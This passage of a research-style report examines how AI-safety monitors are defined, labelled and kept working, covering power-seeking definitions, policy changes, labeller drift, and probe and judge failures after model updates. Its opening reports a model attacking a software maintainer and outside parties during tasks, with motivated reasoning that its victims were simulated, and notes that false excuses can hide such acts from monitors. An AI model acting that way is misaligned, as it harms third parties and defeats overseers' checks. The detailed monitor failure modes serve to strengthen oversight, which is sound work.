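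Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", and the model's arguments support that description. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human developers who use such assistants keep these files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

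The replay doesn't establish what Mythos 5 intended. It changed the facts about the victim, whereas Ward and colleagues' definition requires securing an outcome in advance. The results suggest that harm to the maintainer didn't deter the model, but they don't show that it wanted the harm. To test whether it wanted only the protected data, researchers could supply the data by another route and see whether the attack stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely motive was completing the task, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect. The model's answers to direct questions don't prove what it believed during the task either.

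Labels based on behaviour alone can also be the same for two models that acted for different reasons. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, and Opus 5.5's was mostly about an attack being harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5's restraint is hard to interpret too, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test.

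Another weakness of labels based on written reasoning is that a false excuse can make an action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would, for this reason, probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at the company.

### Three definitions of power-seeking

Power-seeking doesn't have to involve intent at all. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), defined an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the agent can reach n final outcomes, each with a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and it picks the best. Then

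power = n / (n + 1)

Power increases with the number of reachable outcomes, from 1/2 with one to 2/3 with two and 10/11 with ten. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to a situation with more power than the alternative would.

A more familiar approach is to label the resources and influence an agent acquires. Alexander Pan and colleagues did this in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text adventure games in which characters can gain money, social influence and the like. A language model wrote the labels, and Pan and colleagues reported that it was more accurate than human annotators. Accuracy here means agreement with a set of reference labels, so the result doesn't show whether other people would accept those labels.

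*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures a stable tendency instead. Its "self-interest" questions test whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources, access or independence than its task requires, or to keep itself running for longer.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a file it doesn't have permission to change. It could ask for access to that file or to the whole drive.

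| Definition | Asks for the one file | Asks for the whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| More reachable options | Seeks a little power | Seeks much more power |
| Acquired resources or influence | Depends on whether file access counts as a resource | Also depends on this, but a "yes" is more likely |
| Tendency to exceed the task's needs | No sign of it | One sign of it, but a tendency needs repeated tests |

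Even the modest request counts as power-seeking under Turner and colleagues' definition. Permission gives the agent a second option, repairing the file instead of leaving it as it is, so its power rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A monitor trained on such labels would flag a great deal of ordinary work. Someone also has to choose the list of outcomes and the range of possible goals used in the calculation.

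The modest request does not count as power-seeking under Kaplan's definition, but labellers have to decide what the task needs. The agent might reasonably expect to find other broken files elsewhere on the drive. Kaplan kept only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, and so would have excluded a borderline request like this one.

None of the three definitions explains why the agent requests access to the drive. A researcher could have someone else repair the file and check whether the agent still requests access. If it doesn't, the access was probably a means to finishing the task.

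### Measuring a tendency with repeated questions

Kaplan's instrument has 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings. A language model labels each reply as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging, and only declining counts as aligned. In a check on 60 replies, this classifier agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. The reviewers were Kaplan, who labelled 20 replies, and an AI assistant, which labelled all 60, so the check provides little evidence about whether people agree on the labels.

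The instrument measures drift, the change in the share of aligned answers between two versions of a model. Kaplan first had each version answer every question twice to see how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The smallest drift the instrument can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which is about 3 points for a model that nearly always gives the aligned answer and about 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models.

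Kaplan then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct answers. It also shows a reading of power-seeking from each copy's activations, as a percentage of the shift in the copy trained only on harmful answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
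|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Activation reading (% of full shift) | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model looks almost unchanged if it reasons before answering, but much more self-interested if it doesn't. The weights are the same, so a label such as "power-seeking model" is incomplete without the reasoning setting. In a separate run, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at this share from about 21 points to 5. Kaplan found little sign that the model was hiding bad intentions, because under 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

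The activation reading uses a method by Nghiem and colleagues (2026), which finds a direction that separates responses showing a trait from responses that don't. The reading rises steadily with the harmful share of the training data, even where the answers given after reasoning barely change. But training on correct medical advice alone moved the reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. An operator who saw only the raw reading could mistake harmless retraining for an increase in power-seeking.

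Kaplan reports that Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, which tracks seven traits including power-seeking, distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. But the labels in that test described the training data, and Kaplan's readings are averages over 115 prompts. Both results are therefore weak evidence that a probe could recognise a single power-seeking action, such as an unnecessary request for access to the whole drive.

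## What happens when the definition of the category changes?

When a company redefines a category, a monitor trained on the old labels keeps applying the old definition until someone relabels the examples and retrains it. The monitor's behaviour doesn't reveal the mismatch, because the texts and scores can look the same as before.

The definition of a person's birth city hardly changes. A table may list the wrong city, and a city may be renamed, as Leningrad was to St Petersburg, but the labelling rule stays the same and anyone can correct the table. But "harmful" and "honest" depend on standards that a company can rewrite and that labellers can shift without noticing.

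### New inputs, new labels and new encodings

Write x for a text and y for its correct label. The cases a monitor meets follow the distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

where P(x) is how often each text occurs and P(y | x) is the chance that y is its correct label. New kinds of input change the first factor only:

P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x)

Attackers might start disguising requests for malware as poems. The old labels would still be correct, but the monitor might need examples of the new requests.

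In concept drift, the correct label changes for the same text:

P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x) for some x

The definition of the category would change if Reflection AI decided to forbid all network scanning, even by administrators. Some of its old labels would then be wrong, and a probe that had learned them perfectly would misclassify the same requests.

In representation drift, the text and its label stay the same, but an update to the monitored model changes the activation h that a probe reads:

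h_new(x) ≠ h_old(x)

Detecting concept drift requires labeling examples under the new definition and comparing those labels with the monitor's outputs. Watching the monitor alone is not enough, because its score depends only on the text and the weights of the models involved. If the mix of texts and the weights stay the same, so do the average score, the monitor's uncertainty and the number of alarms, even after the definition changes.

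### OpenAI rewrites its standard

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need good judgement when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. OpenAI has built test prompts for the Spec's individual principles, although the Spec isn't a labelling guide for monitors. A label such as "follows the Spec" means little unless it specifies the edition.

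In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new edition with the old one. One principle, that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, moved from "root" level, which users can't override, to "user" level, which they can. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to tidy a project quickly and not to bother reporting side effects, and the agent deletes some saved settings without mentioning it. A labeller could call this a violation under the old edition and acceptable under the new one. However, Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar overall and mentions that Anthropic's Opus model found no practical change from this move, given what users could already do, so the update may reverse few labels.

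*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new rulebook also retires most of the style rules. Labels for a retired rule no longer refer to any current standard.

A rewrite can also make labelling easier. Under the new edition, models should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. A labeller applying this rule wouldn't need to know whether a model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, which was hard to establish for Mythos 5. But Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. An attack on a software maintainer is arguably a direct effect of what the model set out to do, so labellers could still disagree about whether the rule applies.

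### One changed sentence

Suppose a company has 10,000 labelled reports by a coding agent. Its policy counts a report as deceptive if it contains a false statement about the agent's work, which makes 1,000 reports deceptive and 9,000 honest. The company then extends the definition to cover any report that leaves out a failed test. Of the 9,000 reports labelled honest, 500 leave one out, so 5% of the 10,000 labels are now wrong.

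The table shows how a monitor that learned the old labels perfectly would perform on the same reports if it scored the 500 omissions like other honest reports.

| Measure | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reports | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of them caught | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.83 |

The monitor misses every case that the company changed the policy to catch, even though its accuracy is 95%. If the company forgets to update its test set, the monitor will still appear perfect. On that old test set, a monitor that applied the new policy without mistakes would seem to raise false alarms on 500 of the 9,000 "honest" reports, a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and the company might reject it.

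Adding new examples to the old ones doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the company labels 1,000 more reports under the new policy, with the same mix of cases. The training data then contain 50 omissions labelled deceptive and 500 labelled honest. If the probe can't tell these two groups apart, cross-entropy is lowest when it outputs 50/550, or about 0.09, for all of them, so at a threshold of 0.5 it still flags none. The company would need to label more than 10,000 new reports to raise that output above 0.5.

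Correcting the old labels is more efficient. The new policy only widens the category, so the 1,000 deceptive labels stay correct and the company has to check only the other 9,000. If the agent's logs record every failed test, a program can find the 500 omissions. If the new sentence instead covered "any failure the user would consider important", people would have to read the reports and would probably disagree about some of them.

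### Can software detect the change?

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to detect when a toxicity classifier is going out of date. The system compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch on several measures, any one of which can trigger an update. One measure, global text drift, compares how often short sequences of characters occur. Others track the classifier's uncertainty, its average toxicity score, attacks on people's identity, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed.

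The researchers tested the system in two settings. In one, they trained the classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on later ones. In the other, they trained it on toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech examples designed to be difficult for classifiers.

| Measure | Needs human labels? | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
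|---|---|---|---|
| Global text drift | No | 0.078, no alarm | 0.280, no alarm |
| Change in uncertainty | No | +0.007, no alarm | +0.219, alarm |
| Change in average toxicity score | No | −0.001, no alarm | +0.141, alarm |
| Change in rate of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033, alarm | Not available |
| Change in share toxic but missed | Yes | +0.012, alarm | +0.131, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a global measure can miss changes that matter for safety. The Civil Comments result supports this well. The DynaHate result depends more on the choice of threshold, because 0.280 is just below the 0.30 used.

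Neither result isolates concept drift. On Civil Comments, the most natural reading is that P(x) changed, because the later batch contained more identity attacks. But a shift in the annotators' standards could produce the same figures, and ruling that out would require labels from both periods for the same comments. DynaHate contains new kinds of text, but the category may also have changed, from toxicity to hate speech. "You're an idiot" would probably count as toxic, but it isn't hate speech under most definitions.

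Even the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed is ambiguous, because

share toxic but missed = share toxic × (1 − recall)

where recall is the proportion of toxic comments caught. On DynaHate, the reported figures imply that about 55% of the comments were toxic. The researchers aimed for a recall of 85% on Jigsaw, and if the classifier achieved exactly that, about 19% of the Jigsaw comments were toxic. In that case, about 40% of the increase came from there being more toxic comments to miss, and the rest from the classifier missing a larger proportion of them.

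To repair the classifier, the researchers retrained it on 800 labelled examples, chosen mostly because it was likely to misclassify them. Recall on DynaHate rose from 71% to 85%, but the results imply that the share of non-toxic comments it flagged also rose, from about 63% to 71%.

If a company changed its policy while its traffic stayed the same, the first three measures in the table wouldn't move. The last two would move only after someone had relabelled comments under the new policy, and by then the company would already know the policy had changed. Xin and colleagues list policy changes among the real-world complications that their offline experiments leave out.

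### Standards that move without a new policy

People can change how they apply a category even when no one rewrites its definition. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For one group, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and that group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. A group whose share stayed at 50% didn't change their answers in this way.

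The effect appeared even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer. Asking them to answer consistently didn't reduce it. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent people made it smaller but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

The results were similar for more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800 computer-generated faces, people began to see more neutral faces as threats. In another experiment, 84 students acted as ethics reviewers for 240 proposed studies. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually make them itch.

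Something similar could happen to people who label AI traffic. Suppose a company's safeguards work, and the share of clearly harmful requests that its reviewers see falls from 30% to 3%. The reviewers may start marking borderline requests as harmful, so their new labels will conflict with their old ones. The company may also underestimate how much its safeguards have helped.

Whether the wider standard is a mistake depends on the category. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. If a company means its policy to stay fixed, the reviewers' new labels are errors, because the correct answers haven't changed.

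It is hard to predict which way labellers will drift. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, rarity usually makes observers less willing to report a target, and feedback after each answer can affect the direction of this shift. People who label deception rarely get such feedback, because nobody can tell them the right answer. In this respect they resemble Levari and colleagues' participants, who judged questions with no objectively correct answer.

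Labellers also revise a category as they see more examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they evaluated a model that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading the outputs changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require this of only most names. One of the two also gave bad grades to some outputs that they didn't believe were bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

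The study followed nine people working on one task, so it can't show how common criteria drift is. They were also writing new criteria, which are probably less stable than an established company policy. Abdelwahab and colleagues' definitions, for instance, settled after two or three rounds. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would always settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, so a new model that makes new kinds of mistakes could lead people to revise the category again.

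### Classifiers that read the policy

One reply to all this is to stop building the definition into the monitor's weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and the content to be classified as input, then reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A conventional monitor estimates P(y | x) under whatever policy its labels reflected. A policy reader estimates

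P(y | x, π)

where π is the text of the current policy. When the company adds its sentence about failed tests, it can replace the old policy with the new one and use the classifier at once, without retraining. This is a real advantage when policies change often, though a policy reader usually costs more to run than a probe.

A policy reader still has to interpret the wording. In Shankar and colleagues' study, all the participants had a criterion that ruled out entities with hashtags, but they disagreed about what it meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to extract Nike at all, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the hashtag. The software wrote the same check for both, which looked for the hashtag character, so it matched the second person's grades but not the first's. The mismatch arose because the first person hadn't put their requirement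 into words, and a more capable classifier could not have reliably guessed it.

Policy examples can reduce this problem if they cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a reader what to do when the choice is hard. A classifier given such a policy would have to rely on its own interpretation in the hard cases.

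The company also needs new labels to test the classifier. In the example of the 10,000 reports, a classifier that applied the new sentence perfectly would match only 95% of the old labels. The classifier's alarm threshold may also need to change, because one that flags 1% of harmless reports under one policy may flag a different share under another. If the policy defines deception by what the agent intended, the classifier may lack the evidence to apply the definition even when it interprets it correctly.

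The company could instead use a policy reader to relabel its old examples, then retrain a probe that needs less compute on them. Of the 10,000 old labels, 500 are now wrong, so relabelling all of them reduces the number of errors only if the reader mislabels fewer than 5%. A slightly higher error rate might still be acceptable if the reader's mistakes were random, because the old errors all train the probe to ignore omissions.

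## Does a monitor keep working after the model is updated?

A probe often gets worse when a developer fine-tunes the model it monitors, even if the category and every label stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations, which is called representation drift, but the probe still applies its old weights to them. The activations usually still contain the information the probe needs, and operators can often recover it without new labels. But they need labelled examples of bad cases to measure how many the probe now misses.

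### How a rotation breaks a probe

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. The second varies for some unrelated reason, such as the language of the text. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 reads only the first number and flags positive scores, so it makes no mistakes. An update then rotates all the activations by 30 degrees:

| Text | Activation before | Score before | Activation after | Score after |
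|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (1, 3) | 1 | (−0.63, 3.10) | −0.63 |
| Harmful B | (1, −3) | 1 | (2.37, −2.10) | 2.37 |
| Harmless C | (−1, 3) | −1 | (−2.37, 2.10) | −2.37 |
| Harmless D | (−1, −3) | −1 | (0.63, −3.10) | 0.63 |

The probe now misses A and flags D, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. A new probe with w = (0.87, 0.5) would separate the texts perfectly again.

The damage depends on the amount of unrelated variation as well as the angle. If the second number had been 1 or −1 instead of 3 or −3, the same rotation would have left the AUROC at 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a similar result in real models. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, rotated the direction for safety by 30 to 35 degrees in four models, but the AUROC of probes carried over from the original models changed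 by only −0.011 to +0.010.

### Twelve updates, four monitors

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how often routine updates cause this kind of damage. It used two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and twelve updates of two main types.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to run. It is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) describes 4-bit versions as standard in deployment, so a probe trained on the full-precision model is often used on a model with different weights.

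Fine-tuning changes behaviour on purpose. LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", is a cheap way to do it. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

A rank-16 correction (the size Duan used) to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 numbers to train, instead of the full matrix's 16.8 million. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on top of a quantised model.

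Duan trained linear probes on the original models at six layers, repeating the training on five random subsamples of the data. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample is a cell, and Duan completed 2,520 cells. In each, Duan ran the same test prompts through the updated model and scored them with the old probe.

| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
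|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | 0.8% to 3.3% of cells | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning held in both models. But the cells are far from independent, because many differ only in the subsample and the LoRA results come from three sets of training data. Quantisation isn't always harmless. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation lowered the AUROC of probes on a smaller Qwen model by 0.036 on average, with most of the drop at one layer.

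Fine-tuning may do so much damage partly because models don't keep safety separate from everything else, so training on an unrelated task could easily disturb the representations a safety probe reads. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found that prompts with different safety implications activate overlapping representations in five open models.

### Are crisp categories more stable?

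Duan's four monitors differed even more than the updates might suggest:

| Monitor | What it separates | Median AUROC before | Fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Texts with and without marked personal information | 0.848 | 57% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.946 | 36% |
| High stakes | High- and low-stakes versions of template prompts | 0.983 | 21% |
| Refusal | Unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | 8% |

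These rates include quantisation, which caused only 16 large drops in all. Among the fine-tuned cells alone, the rate for personal data must be at least 82%.

Personal data is arguably the most clearly defined of these categories, since a text either contains someone's phone number or doesn't. Yet probes for harmfulness, which is much more open to dispute, held up better. This is evidence against the idea that probes for clearly defined categories survive updates better than probes for fuzzy ones.

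The ranking is weak evidence, though, because it has other possible explanations. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal data from text, which probably changed the activations the probe was reading. That can't be the full explanation, because in Duan's later repair tests the personal-data probes' AUROC also fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under safety fine-tuning. The high-stakes prompts were also synthetic, so their labels were much more clear-cut than the concept is in ordinary use.

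The ranking also matches how good the probes were before the update. Suppose an update reduces the separation between the two classes by 20%, and the scores follow normal distributions. A probe that starts at 0.993 falls to 0.975, while one that starts at 0.848 falls to 0.794. The same relative reduction therefore counts as a large drop for the personal-data monitor but not for the refusal monitor. Four monitors are too few to separate the effect of crispness from the effect of starting quality.

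Refusal monitoring also held up less well in a different experiment. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, the dataset behind Duan's refusal monitor, and then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average, compared with a median loss of half a point for Duan's monitor.

A precise definition determines which label is correct, but it has no obvious effect on where a model represents the category or how easily training moves that representation. Its practical advantage is that people can quickly label new examples and train another probe.

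### Has the information moved or disappeared?

Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly moved.

Training a new probe requires labels, but another repair, called realignment, doesn't. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts new activations into old ones:

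A h_new(x) ≈ h_old(x)

The old probe then scores A h_new(x). In the two-number example, A would rotate the activations back by 30 degrees. The operator has to keep the old model, or at least its activations on the chosen prompts, but one map can work for every probe at a given layer.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105, the probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The test for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the actual recovery was close to complete. For personal data, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Performance got worse when Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, so the repair depends on comparing the same prompt in both models.

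Longer training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued training small models, and the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. Realignment with about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes' performance. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and the rest required stretching or skewing the space, so the two-number example is simpler than what happens in practice. None of Dingeto's models had more than 160 million parameters, and larger models may drift more slowly.

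An update can also remove the information a probe relies on. In another of Dingeto's experiments, training pushed a model's activations towards versions of them reconstructed from text descriptions. Newly trained probes then failed too, so no realignment could have made the old ones work again. Discovering this required labels, because new probes can't be trained without them.

### How false alarms can rise fifteenfold while AUROC barely moves

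Duan judged probes mainly by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) examined what happens when an operator keeps the same threshold after the model is updated. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later public version.

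The largest change came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell from 0.9170 to 0.9112. That 0.0058 drop was the largest AUROC change in either direction across the 18 main comparisons. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale.

In this invented example, the probe flags any prompt that scores 7 or more, and an update shifts every score by the same amount.

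| Change to scores | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 8, 9, 10 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Up by 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 11, 12, 13 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Down by 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.95 |

The order of the scores hasn't changed, so the AUROC hasn't either. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If that average then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the false-positive rate rises to about 15%.

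Real updates also change how spread out the scores are. Shire and Kim calculated what the false-positive rate would be if only the average and spread of the harmless scores had changed. In a set of 63 comparisons, the calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate 90% of the time, compared with 73% when the calculation included only the change in the average.

The Mistral probe also caught more harmful prompts after the update, 79% instead of 40%, so the main problem was the extra false alarms. Many of these were on safe prompts that merely sound dangerous. At one layer, the probe flagged 48% of such prompts, up from 5% before the update.

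A later Mistral update, from version 0.1 of the instruction-following model to version 0.2, had the opposite effect. The monitor went from catching 74% of harmful prompts to catching 37%, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator watching only AUROC would have had little reason to suspect the drop.

Not every comparison showed a change this large. In the first part of the study, which mostly covered updates that turned a base model into an instruction-following one, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second part, which mainly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The two parts also formatted the prompts differently, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

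Safety training may disrupt a monitor more than other fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or safety data for the same number of steps. Safety data moved the probe's false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as general instructions did. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the space that the probe classifies as harmful. The result rests on one training run for each dataset. If it holds, updating a model to make it safer could make its monitor less reliable.

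### Resetting the threshold

An operator can check for this problem by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, running them through the updated model, and counting how many the probe flags. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check detected 94% of the changes that had doubled or halved the false-positive rate, and correctly raised no alarm on 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of the same changes.

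To repair the monitor, the operator picks a new threshold that flags 1% of the same prompts under the updated model. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this on the main probes, the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. One common type of map left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 updates tested, and a map restricted to rotations did so in 13. A map can restore nearly the right order of scores and still misplace the few highest scores on harmless inputs, which determine the false-positive rate. So an operator who realigns a probe should check the threshold afterwards.

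Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before. With the threshold reset after the large Mistral update, the share it caught fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on another.

### Probes that can move between models

Another approach is to train the probe on measurements that updates are less likely to disturb. Bakker and Louizos describe each text by how its activation compares with the activations of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. For an activation h and an anchor's activation aᵢ, the measurement is the angle between them:

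θᵢ = arccos(h · aᵢ / (|h| |aᵢ|))

The probe's input is a list of these angles, one for each anchor, instead of h. If an update rotated h and all the anchors together, the angles would not change. The main version joins the activations from several layers into one vector before measuring the angles.

The refusal training that lowered ordinary probes' AUROC by about 5 to 10 points lowered this version's by between 0.1 and 4.2 points. The geometric argument may not explain the smaller loss. The experiment kept the anchors' activations from the old model, and recomputing them with the new one didn't reliably help. A version that measured angles at one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in every test on the larger Qwen model, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers.

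The same method can transfer a probe to an entirely different model. In tests on safety labels, transferred probes kept 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model. But a transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the information was present. Bakker and Louizos needed labelled answers from GPT-OSS to discover that the transfer had failed.

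### Why missed cases are harder to check

Harmless examples are usually easy to collect, so an operator can measure and correct the false-positive rate for almost any category. But tests on harmless examples can't reveal a change in the rate of missed cases. Suppose an update to the model in the invented example lowers only the harmful scores by 3. The harmless prompts still score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the probe still flags none of them, but it now catches one in four harmful prompts, down from three in four.

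Unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute for labelled examples when resetting a probe's threshold. Shire and Kim reset the threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of traffic as before. This worked when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of the harmful prompts, because the threshold had risen to keep the number of alarms constant. For deception, nobody knows the true share or whether an update has changed it.

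A direct way to check is to keep trusted positive examples and score them again after every update. For cyber misuse, a company can store harmful requests, whose labels will stay correct as long as its policy doesn't change. With 100 such requests, a measured catch rate of 74% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, small enough to notice a fall like the one in the later Mistral update. For birth city, a researcher can generate as many questions as needed from the table.

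A stored lie is less useful because its label depended on evidence about what the old model believed, and the updated model may believe something else. The updated model also didn't write the lie, so its activations while reading the transcript may differ from those it would have while lying. The operator would need to collect new lies from the updated model and establish its beliefs again. Realignment doesn't avoid this, because it can only match the two models on the prompts used to fit the map. If the update taught the model a new way to deceive, those prompts may contain no examples of it. Probes that do well on prompted lies already tend to do much worse on lies trained into the model.

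## Do prompted language-model judges avoid these problems?

Prompted judges avoid the problems of training a monitor, but not those of defining the category or finding correct labels. A prompted judge is a language model that reads a transcript and a written definition and gives a verdict, as gpt-oss-safeguard does with a company's policy. It needs no labelled training set, so it can't pick up a shortcut from one. It also reads text instead of activations, so fine-tuning the monitored model doesn't change how the judge's input is encoded. But someone still has to write the definition, and only labelled cases can show whether the judge applies it correctly.

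### Written rules instead of labelled examples

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave language models either the social network Bluesky's written moderation policy or past decisions to generalise from. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only 27 of the posts broke the rules, so the test couldn't have detected a small difference. With the policy, Gemini caught about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts.

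The policy's level of detail mattered more. Adding specific rules and exceptions for each label roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. To measure this, the researchers had to label 4,000 posts by hand. Two people judged each post, with a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled disagreements.

Judges also respond to wording that shouldn't matter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that when a policy became more lenient, at least 99% of the changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. But verdicts also changed when the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, and the share of responses the judge classified as harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. An operator who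 rewrites a policy therefore needs labelled cases to tell intended changes in verdicts from accidental ones.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes avoiding the prompt. Its system compares new content with stored cases, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. A company changes the policy by relabelling the cases. This removes the sensitivity to prompt wording but brings back the labelling work.

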